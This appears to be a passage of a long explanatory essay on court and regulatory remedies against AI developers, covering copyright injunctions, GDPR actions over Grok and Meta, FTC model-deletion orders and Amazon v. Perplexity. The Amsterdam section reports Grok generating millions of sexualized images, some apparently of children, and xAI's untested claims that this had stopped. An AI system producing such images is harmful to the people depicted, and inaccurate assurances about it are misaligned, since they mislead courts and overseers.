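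A filter like Anthropic's would stop users from seeing the lyrics but would leave them stored in the model, which the court found to be a separate infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests some combination of filters, licenses and retraining for later versions. OpenAI could presumably satisfy the storage ban more cheaply by running the models on servers outside Germany, though it would still need a filter or a license for what German users see.

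The injunction against OpenAI was easier to obtain under German law than it would have been under American law. Section 97 of the German Copyright Act entitles an owner whose rights have been infringed to an injunction if there is a risk of repetition. German courts presume that risk from the first infringement, and the defendant can normally remove it only by signing a promise to stop that carries a contractual penalty. The owner does not have to prove irreparable harm or show that damages would be inadequate, and the judge does not weigh hardships as an American judge must under *eBay*. Section 100 lets defendants pay money instead if an injunction would hurt them disproportionately, but only if they acted neither deliberately nor negligently. This exception did not help OpenAI, because the court also awarded damages, which require fault under German law. A German judge who found infringement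 on the evidence in *Concord* would therefore not have needed to ask about lost deals.

A company that breaches such an order risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. A plaintiff who wins at first instance can usually enforce the judgment during an appeal by posting security, but must compensate the defendant if the appeal succeeds. There is no public sign that GEMA has enforced its order against OpenAI. It may not need to, because an injunction is useful in negotiating license fees even if GEMA never enforces it. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that GEMA has said it wants such fees in its parallel case against the music generator Suno. OpenAI's appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court was still pending at the end of July 2026.

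On 31 July 2026, the Munich court barred Suno from copying certain songs or training its model on them without permission, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). The case concerned six songs, including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young," and Suno had admitted using "Forever Young" during development. Lee refused to make this kind of order. GEMA avoided her objection about scope by naming the songs, but this also made the order narrow, and a developer could leave six songs out of its training data with no noticeable effect. The judgment is not final.

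### Whether a court can have a model destroyed

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ordered anyone to withdraw or destroy a generative model for copyright infringement. The Munich storage ban comes closest, but it covers only nine song lyrics and applies only in Germany.

American judges do have a power that might extend that far. Section 503 of the Copyright Act lets them impound infringing copies while a case is pending and, in a final judgment, order "destruction or other reasonable disposition." The power covers two kinds of object: copies that someone made or used in violation of copyright, and equipment for producing such copies, for which the statute's examples include plates, molds and film negatives. A plaintiff could argue that a model is itself an infringing copy, as the Munich court held, or that it works like a printing plate because it can produce infringing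 copies on demand. The New York Times relied on section 503 in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, which asks for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. (The best-known order in that litigation went the other way and made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT logs as evidence.)

Both arguments have weaknesses. If training is fair use, the copies made for training don't infringe, and the plaintiff has to rely on what the model retains or produces. The comparison with a printing plate is also strained, since a plate prints one work and a model produces mostly text that doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Destruction is also discretionary under the statute, which provides that a court "may" order it. A judge who could require a filter instead would probably find that more reasonable, especially for a hosted model, whose developer can add one at any time.

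In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, some of which it had bought and scanned and others it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. According to The Conference Board's *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case* (2025), Alsup at first rejected the settlement because it lacked detail on the claims process and on Anthropic's future liability, then gave it preliminary approval.

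The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to keep them as evidence. It does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model, or to destroy the scans of books it bought. These terms fit Alsup's ruling that the pirated library was the infringement. The plaintiffs would have had to overturn his view of training on appeal before they had much of a claim to the models.

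### The names OpenAI had to drop

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, launched with a feature called Cameo that put a person's likeness into generated videos. A company called Cameo, which sells personalized videos from celebrities, sued over the name in October 2025. The case went to Judge Lee, who had denied the music publishers' request. On 21 November, less than a month after Cameo sued, she granted a TRO barring OpenAI from using "cameo" or confusing variations for any Sora function, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporarily Blocked From Using 'Cameo' in Sora IP Lawsuit* (2025). In December she extended it by 45 days because she could not finish her decision before it expired. She granted a preliminary injunction on 14 February 2026, finding that Cameo would probably win, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports. OpenAI filed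 a notice of appeal in March.

The second dispute began in June 2025, after OpenAI bought io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. iyO, a small company developing an in-ear "audio computer," said that confusion over the names had scared off its investors. Judge Trina Thompson of the same court granted a TRO, and OpenAI removed the name from its website and promotional material, according to Fortune (2025). iyO later sought sanctions over a post on OpenAI's website, but Thompson found no violation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the TRO in December even though OpenAI had not yet sold a device, writing that infringement "does not require any actual sale," as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Trademark Injunction Against OpenAI Company* (2025).

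In February 2026 OpenAI told Thompson that it had decided to drop the name, and asked her to leave the TRO in place and postpone the next hearing until January 2027. She called this "a red flag" because the new date fell about a month before OpenAI said it might launch its hardware. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reports that she granted the preliminary injunction on 23 April. The TRO had by then lasted ten months. A developer that wants to avoid an injunction by making promises about its conduct would do better to copy Anthropic, which made a promise about filters that the court can enforce.

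Under the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020, a trademark owner who shows that it will probably win is presumed to face irreparable harm unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Cameo and iyO therefore started with this presumption, whereas the music publishers lost because they could not show irreparable harm. Cameo and iyO also relied on a settled legal test, whether consumers are likely to confuse the two names, while the publishers had to seek an order before courts had settled whether training was lawful.

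Bans on using a name are also easier to define and monitor. An order not to use *cameo* in Sora is clear, and anyone with the app can check whether OpenAI is complying. To check a ban on training with certain lyrics, a court would need access to the developer's data, and to comply, the developer would have to find every copy of each lyric among billions of web pages. A ban on a name is also less disruptive. OpenAI renamed its feature "Characters," according to Particle.news, and users could go on making the same videos, so the balance of hardships in such a case usually clearly favors the trademark owner. A company ordered to withdraw a trained model could lose the product and everything it had spent on training.

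## European courts and personal data: the Grok and Meta AI cases

People whose posts or photographs end up in an AI system rarely have a copyright claim worth bringing, but in Europe they may have a privacy claim. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids a company to use information about an identifiable person unless it has one of six legal grounds. The best known is consent, but AI developers more often rely on "legitimate interest". This ground lets a company use data without consent if it has a lawful purpose, it needs the data for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

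Each EU country has a data protection regulator, but a company active across Europe answers mainly to its lead regulator, the one in the country where it has its European headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for X and for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Consumer groups and other nonprofits can also go to court, and two have done so over AI.

### X's promise to the Irish High Court

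In May 2024 X began using its European users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. The Irish regulator turned to section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 rather than open an ordinary inquiry, which often takes years. Kelly and O'Shea explain that the section lets the regulator ask the High Court to order a company to suspend, restrict or stop its use of personal data when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. The regulator had never used the section before, and no other lead regulator in Europe had taken such a step.

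The case came before Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds on 8 August 2024. That day, X undertook to stop training Grok on the public posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). The judge then adjourned the case until September (Irish Legal News, *X to suspend use of EU users’ data for training AI chatbot*). On 4 September, X made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the proceedings (The Irish Times, *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, 2024). The Data Protection Commission (2024) said it had acted urgently because it thought the training put users' fundamental rights at risk, but no judge ruled on whether it was right.

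An undertaking to a court binds a company much as an injunction does, since breaking one is contempt. X's undertaking covered only posts it had processed during a twelve-week period and did not settle whether it could train on later ones. Syrenis, a company that sells privacy software, reports that X also promised to delete the data. But deleting a post from a training set does not remove what a finished model has already learned from it, and the reported terms did not require X or xAI to delete or retrain any model. xAI released a test version of its next model, Grok-2, within a week of the August hearing, and those terms did not require any change to it even if it had learned from the posts.

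The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit, for a common position on models trained with personal data. In its December 2024 opinion, the Board accepted that a regulator may order a company to erase data it used unlawfully and, in some cases, the model itself. No European regulator appears to have used that power against a major chatbot, although the US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models in consumer-protection cases.

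### Cologne lets Meta start training

If a court cannot easily undo training, the best time to ask for an injunction is before training starts. A German consumer group had that chance in 2025. Meta had planned to train its AI on Europeans' posts in 2024, but postponed the project and worked with the Irish regulator on safeguards, including a right to object and measures to remove identifying details. In April 2025, Meta announced that training would begin on 27 May, according to Freshfields (2025). The Irish regulator did not forbid this. It told Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

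Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association for the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April. When that failed, it applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May for an injunction against the training. It mainly argued that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest because the company had not shown that it needed so much personal data or that using it was proportionate.

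It also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts the largest platforms. Article 5(2)(b) bars these platforms from combining personal data from one of their main services with data from another without the user's consent. Meta intended to put posts from Facebook and Instagram into the same training data.

The court heard the parties on Thursday 22 May and dismissed the application the next day, four days before the training date. heise online's *Urgent decision* sets out its reasoning on legitimate interest:

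- Training an AI model is a legitimate purpose.
- Training requires large amounts of data, which nobody can reliably anonymize in full, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
- Meta's interests outweighed those of its users, who had known about the plan since 2024 and could object.

Using only content that adults had posted publicly helped Meta. A plan to train on private messages would have been much harder to defend on the third point.

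The court's preliminary view was that Meta was not unlawfully combining data under the Digital Markets Act, because it was not linking a person's Facebook profile with their Instagram profile. On this reading, a company may mix data from two services as long as it does not build a profile of an individual. This fits the aim of stopping platforms from profiling people, but the text of Article 5(2)(b) does not clearly require it, and the court had no earlier case law on the question.

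The strongest doubts about the ruling concern people who had no real chance to object. Thomas Fuchs, the data protection commissioner of Hamburg, told the court that Meta could lawfully use what people had posted since mid-2024, when they could have known of its plans, but this left out years of older posts. He had started his own urgent proceedings shortly before the training date to block training on Germans' data for at least three months (Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025)), but he dropped them after the Cologne ruling. People who appear in a friend's public photograph are in a worse position, because Meta may have no way to inform them.

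The Cologne court ruled in eleven days, while the music publishers in California waited sixteen months. A European court can evidently act before training starts, and the consumer group lost because the court rejected its legal arguments. The group could not appeal, but it could still bring a full case. By the time it won, Meta would have trained its models on the posts, and the group would need the kind of order over finished models that the Irish regulator did not get.

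### Amsterdam bans undressing by Grok

A court can restrict what a hosted model produces without altering the model's training. Around 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let users edit any picture on the platform with Grok, and many used it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026), the researchers examined 20,000 images and extrapolated to the 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X. The estimate for children rests on 101 images in the sample, so it is rough, but the true number was very probably in the tens of thousands.

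X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced technical limits on 14 January. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly. Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February and received no reply. On 19 February it applied for summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge can make an enforceable provisional order after a single hearing. The judge heard the case on 12 March and ruled on 26 March, five weeks after the application.

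Offlimits sued xAI, X's American company and X's Irish company. Dutch law allows a foundation to sue on behalf of people whose interests it exists to protect, and in a public-interest case it does not have to name them. An American nonprofit would find this much harder. The three families in the Wren example might have obtained an order covering only three accounts, while Offlimits could ask for one protecting everyone living in the Netherlands.

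The companies agreed that Grok should not produce such images. They said that they had already stopped it with new filters on 4 and 20 January, and on 6 March their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed them. On 9 March Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) lists other problems with the companies' position:

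- They called it impossible to generate child abuse images with Grok, but also told the court that no one could technically guarantee 100% compliance.
- The January measures apparently did not cover Grok's standalone app.
- They repeated Offlimits' prompts and Grok on X refused them, but they had not tried prompts that specified a child's age, because doing so is illegal.

The last point is difficult for a developer, because the most direct test of the filter would be a crime. But xAI had made the problem worse by claiming to be certain of something it had not tested. It might have done better to make a more modest claim and back it with records of the tests it could lawfully run.

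The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge said this might affect liability but did not prevent an injunction. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to stop the images, whether or not it shares liability with its users. The plaintiffs in the Napster case, by contrast, had to show that Napster was probably liable for its users' copying before they could get an injunction.

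For images of real people, the judge relied on the GDPR, because undressing someone in a photograph uses that person's data without consent. For child abuse images, which may not show a real person, he relied on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts. He held that "justified doubt" about the filters was enough to make the case urgent. Like a German judge in a copyright case, he did not weigh the companies' losses against the harm to victims. The companies had said that they too wanted to get rid of the images, so they would have had few losses to cite.

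### What the order forbids

The first ban prohibits xAI from "generating and/or distributing sexual imagery" with a function that partly or wholly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. The second prohibits it from making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing child pornography, as Dutch law defines it, in the Netherlands. xAI must also explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. X's Irish company may not offer Grok on the platform while Grok breaches either ban. X's American company may not do so while Grok breaches the first ban, but the second does not restrict it in this way because the judge had no jurisdiction over images of fictional people that it distributes abroad.

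Offlimits (2026) argues that the undressing ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. This is largely right. Blocking Dutch users would not be enough, since someone in Belgium could upload a photograph of a Dutch resident, and xAI has no reliable way to recognize one. Switching the function off everywhere is the simplest way to comply. Still, xAI would not breach the order if Grok generated an undressed image of someone who lives in Canada, so victims elsewhere cannot rely on it.

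The order is stricter than the one StreamCast faced, which required the most effective filter available. The Amsterdam judge forbade the images outright, reasoning that if the companies had made them impossible, as they claimed, they would owe nothing. If the order is read literally, a single image that gets past the filter is a breach, even if xAI has done everything feasible. The term "sexual imagery" is also broad enough that people could disagree about what it covers. The judge himself could not say whether a picture of a girl in a partly transparent top, whom Offlimits described as about 14, counted as child pornography, and he left the question open.

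*The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), a summary published by the European Audiovisual Observatory, interprets the ruling as making both X and xAI responsible for preventing unlawful output, even though other people write the prompts. The ruling is provisional and comes from one trial judge, so other courts need not follow it. In July 2026, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok after the chatbot produced sexualized images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The High Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

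Future plaintiffs in the EU may have an easier task because they can now point to a specific rule about AI nudification tools instead of deriving one from privacy law. An EU ban on these tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

### How daily penalties work

Each company that disobeys the Amsterdam order owes €100,000 for every day or part of a day, up to €10 million. Dutch lawyers call this a *dwangsom*, a penalty payment meant to force compliance. The judge sets the amount in the original order, so the plaintiff does not have to return to court to prove contempt. Once a bailiff serves the judgment on the company, each day of disobedience adds to a debt that the plaintiff can collect. A company that denies disobeying can ask a judge to stop the collection.

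Penalties for breaching the Grok order go to the plaintiff, Offlimits, so it has a reason to keep testing Grok and could use any penalties to pay for the tests. In Germany, fines for breaching the order GEMA won against OpenAI would go to the state.

The cap weakens the threat, because a company that ignored the order would reach €10 million after 100 days and then owe nothing more unless a judge set a new penalty. PPC Land cites a projection that put X's advertising revenue at $1.25 billion for 2025, or about $3.4 million a day. The daily penalty for one company, about $115,000, is roughly 3% of that. This would probably be enough for a minor feature, since few companies would pay it to keep an undressing tool that they publicly disown. But €10 million would be a small expense for a developer ordered to halt its most valuable model, and a court would have to set a far larger sum.

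A Dutch judge can also lift or reduce a penalty when the company cannot comply. xAI might use that rule if a few images still got through the best available filter, although the judge could answer that xAI can always switch the function off. Neither side appears to have announced an appeal or any payment. xAI's Dutch lawyer referred questions about the ruling to the company (Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026)). X maintained that it had restricted the function in January (The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*).

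### Italy acts without a court

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, and the Garante issued it without going to a judge or hearing from the company first. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no evident legal ground for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, did not tell people about it, and did not check users' ages.

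The order concerned data, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked access there. On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to have the order lifted. OpenAI published fuller information about its training, gave people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

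No court case in this section removed a product from a whole country as quickly as the Garante removed ChatGPT from Italy. The Garante could both investigate and decide the case, and OpenAI had a strong reason to negotiate because it was losing Italian users every day. But OpenAI did not have to retrain its models. The chatbot returned with better notices and a way to object, while its models had already been trained on the data that concerned the Garante.

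The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, so the Irish regulator is now its lead regulator too. Another country's regulator can still intervene in an emergency, as Fuchs tried to do in Hamburg, but normally only within its own territory and for up to three months.

The Irish regulator has also obtained a pause without going to court. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training models on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Published on 4 December, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) describes similar talks with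 several global technology companies. A request is quicker than a lawsuit, and X knew from its experience in 2024 that a lawsuit could follow. But X does not appear to have given a court any undertaking this time, so if it resumed the training it would not be in contempt, and the regulator would have to start a new case in the High Court.

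## US consumer-protection orders to delete models

The Irish and Italian regulators made companies stop using personal data but did not make them destroy their trained models. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has several times required a company to destroy its models too. Such an order is called a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement.

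*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces these deletion orders to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to delete the data and any algorithm that originated from the data "in whole or in part." The same year, the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but did not order it to delete the algorithm that the data had helped train. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner, objected that Google would keep a more valuable algorithm after paying the fine. When the FTC ordered deletion again in the Everalbum case, he called it "an important course correction."

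### Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. It trained face recognition on its users' pictures so that the app could group photos of the same person. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about their control over this, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after leading them to expect deletion. The order became final in May 2021. Its terms, set out in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave Everalbum:

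- 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- 90 days to delete the face embeddings (strings of numbers that describe a face) of everyone who had not expressly consented to them;
- 90 days to delete every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

The third item had no exception for consent, so a model had to be deleted even if most of the people in its training photos had consented to their use.

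Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a sworn compliance report after a year. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC promised to publish that report. But the order did not require an outside expert to check that the models were gone. The FTC could demand records, interview willing employees and send investigators posing as customers. Those methods might expose a product that still ran on an old model, but they would probably miss a copy on a private server.

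The second case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app from WW, formerly Weight Watchers. WW and Kurbo Inc marketed the app to children as young as eight and collected their health information without the parental consent that federal law requires, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc and WW International Inc*. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million. They also had 90 days to destroy any model developed wholly or partly with the children's data and to swear that they had done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). They could keep the data only where a parent had since consented. They also had to tell the FTC how they had notified parents and for how many accounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*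 (2022).

According to the FTC, a federal court approved the WW order on 3 March 2022, so breaching it would be contempt of court. The FTC itself issued the Everalbum order, and the usual penalty for breaching such an order is a civil fine.

The Rite Aid case was mainly about the harm a system did to people. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to do so in Black and Asian neighborhoods. Employees followed customers, searched them, or accused them in front of their families. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and had filled its database with poor-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones.

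In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance* reports that the company had 45 days to delete the photos and videos, and 60 days to identify the third parties that had received them and instruct those parties to delete their copies. The chief executive had to certify compliance every year.

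The order also required the deletion of models and algorithms derived from the images. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier. If so, losing the models did it little harm, but its vendors had more to lose. Miller, Gupte and Martinez, lawyers at the firm Dentons, warned that a vendor that had trained on the store images might find it difficult and costly to recover a model free of that data. The vendors were not parties to the case, however. The order required Rite Aid to instruct them to delete, and a vendor that ignored the instruction would not obviously be in contempt.

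### Legal powers that no court has tested

All these companies settled. Everalbum admitted nothing and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. Rite Aid said when it settled that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion. The FTC's orders therefore show what companies will accept to end an investigation, which may be more or less than a judge would impose on a company that contested the case.

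No statute mentions model deletion, so the FTC relies on two general powers in the FTC Act. It can order a company to stop an unfair or deceptive practice after agency proceedings, and under section 13(b) it can ask a federal court for an injunction.

The Supreme Court narrowed the second power in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about deceptive payday loans. It held unanimously that section 13(b) lets courts grant injunctions but does not let them make a company hand over money it has already gained. If deleting a model counts as taking away past gains, the decision might rule that out too. According to legal scholar Margot Kaminski's Jotwell review of his article, Wilf-Townsend argues that courts can still order deletion as an injunction because it governs what the company does from now on and involves no payment.

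Calling deletion an injunction seems right, but FTC officials have made that harder to argue. They named the remedy after disgorgement, the legal term for surrendering wrongful profits, and Chopra said the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception," which a defendant would certainly quote. The FTC would also have to show that the model is likely to cause harm in future, which is easier to show for a faulty shoplifter detector than for a chatbot whose training included a few messages it should not have used.

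*AMG Capital* also helps explain why deletion became popular. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. WW paid a penalty only because the children's privacy law provides for one. Kaminski suggests that the commissioners may have been developing deletion as a substitute for the monetary remedies they had lost. This could account for the run of orders after 2021, including those against the doorbell company Ring and the antivirus company Avast, but not for the remedy's origin, since the FTC had used it against Cambridge Analytica two years before *AMG Capital*.

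Another limit comes from *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). An employee of the medical laboratory LabMD had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, exposing the records of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonable" data security program. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD what to do or stop doing, and a judge could not fairly punish a company for failing to meet such a vague standard.

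An order to delete the face recognition models trained on Ever's photos easily passes that test. The same wording could be vague for a large AI developer, which may use one model's answers to train the next, because it is unclear whether the second model was developed "in part" with the first model's data. A careful order would have to name the models or define which later models derived from them it covers.

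### Deleting a large general model

Suppose Wren, the invented chatbot, cost $500 million to train on 10 trillion words, and 100 million of those words came from messages by children whose parents had not consented. The messages make up 0.001% of the training data, so a proportional share of the training cost would be $5,000.

Under the FTC's usual wording, any use of the messages is enough, so the agency could prove its case from the company's training records. Finding the messages in the model would be much harder. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of deletion, explains that training distributes the influence of data throughout a model's parameters, so an engineer could not cut out a block of weights that holds the children's messages. Models sometimes repeat their training text word for word, which is how GEMA proved its case in Munich, but Wren may have learned from the messages without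 being able to reproduce any of them.

Measuring how much the messages contributed would be even harder. The most direct method is to retrain Wren without them and compare the results, which would cost another $500 million. The comparison might still be inconclusive. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) notes that merely changing the order of the training examples alters a model's parameters and outputs. The effect of so small a share of the data could easily be lost among such differences.

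Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are years old, and the leading developers probably spend far more on their current ones. Retraining also takes time. If Wren's company had 90 days to delete the model and needed six months to replace it, 20 million people would lose the service for three months. A judge could avoid this by letting the company run the old model until the new one was ready, but the company would keep profiting from the children's data until then.

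Machine unlearning might be a cheaper and more precise remedy than retraining. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* accepts this in principle, but cautions that a regulator would have to ask whether a given method is feasible and how well it works on the data involved. With Wren, nobody could measure the influence to begin with, so the company would struggle to prove that it had removed it.

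### Whether deletion is proportionate

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawful item in the training data means the whole model must be deleted, regardless of what the item contributed or whether the company knew about it. Traditional disgorgement takes only the gains caused by the wrongdoing. On that principle, Everalbum should have lost its models and Wren's company should not. He also worries that in private lawsuits the threat of deletion could turn a small claim into one that endangers the company. In an earlier paper, *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), he argued that the remedy would probably be disproportionate in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI.

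He proposes that judges ask how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If little of it did, they could still order deletion after considering how culpable the company was, what each side and the public stood to lose, and whether a filter, further training or unlearning would be enough.

The main argument for deletion is deterrence. *Position* argues that if a company has to delete only the raw data after its model has shipped, it keeps the model it wanted the data for. Taking data is then rational whenever the expected penalty is lower than the price of a license. Rebecca Slaughter, another FTC commissioner, wanted companies to learn from the orders that illegal collection was "Not worth it." Kaminski adds a practical objection to Wilf-Townsend's test. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a dollar value on a loss of privacy, but applying the test means estimating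 what share of a model's value came from particular data, which brings back the problem of valuation.

The deterrence argument is convincing for a company that knew it was breaking the law, but much less convincing for one that illegally collected a few files among billions. It also depends on other penalties being weak. If Congress let the FTC impose a large fine for a first offense, the agency could make illegal data collection unprofitable without destroying a model that millions of people use.

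Christina Lee, whose article Kaminski reviews, thinks the FTC has been using two remedies under one name. The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete models because of where their data came from. Rite Aid's order was more like the recall of a dangerous product, which depends on what the product does and does not require proof of wrongdoing. Lee's distinction matters for general AI systems because many of the fears about them do not involve stolen data. A chatbot trained entirely on licensed text could still give dangerous advice, and only the recall theory would apply to it.

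Recalls also range from a warning label or a small repair to a complete halt in sales, so an agency can start with something milder than destruction. Lee is especially wary of deleting general models because other companies build products on them. A hospital's software might stop working because a developer the hospital had never dealt with misused someone's data.

### The FTC's retreat since 2025

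In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the FTC to review all its orders and to modify or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation." The first order the FTC cancelled under the plan, on 22 December 2025, was against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing service, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Rytr had agreed in 2024 to stop offering a tool that wrote customer reviews, which the FTC said could flood websites with fakes. The order did not require Rytr to delete any models.

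The FTC concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that its original complaint had not described any violation of the law. The complaint had not alleged that any false review was published, and the tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. This reasoning would not easily justify undoing the Everalbum or WW orders, which rested on specific claims of deception or of collecting children's data illegally. The FTC could set aside Everalbum's order, which runs until 2041, but that would not restore a model the company had destroyed. Changing WW's order would require a judge's agreement.

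The FTC's March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid is better evidence of the agency's current view of deletion. In 2014 OkCupid had given about 3 million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, contrary to its privacy policy. The settlement forbids OkCupid and its owner from misrepresenting how they handle data. It imposed no fine and did not require Clarifai to delete anything, according to the Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported that on the day the FTC announced the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion as one of "the more extreme measures" but said that all options remained on the table.

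Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April. It told the office of Democratic Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Trahan welcomed this but said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place," according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). Clarifai had held the photos for twelve years by then, and it may have lost very little by giving up models of that age. Without an order, it has no continuing duty to report to the FTC.

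State attorneys general can still act when the FTC does not, because *AMG Capital* interprets a federal statute and does not limit their powers under state consumer-protection laws. Florida's attorney general would not have to prove irreparable harm to obtain a temporary injunction against using a model. Destroying the model before trial would be hard to justify, since nobody could restore it if the state later lost. A judge could instead order the company to take the model offline and keep the weights in secure storage until trial.

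## Amazon v. Perplexity: an order against an AI agent, granted and overturned

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as shopping, instead of only answering questions. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts and to destroy the data the agent had collected there. The Ninth Circuit stayed the order before it took effect and overturned it in August, so Perplexity never had to obey it.

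### What the agent does in an Amazon account

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer much as Google Chrome does. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can search Amazon and place orders while the user is logged in. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains how the work is divided:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's request.
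3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then requests the next page.

Perplexity's servers choose the steps, but every request that reaches Amazon comes from the user's computer.

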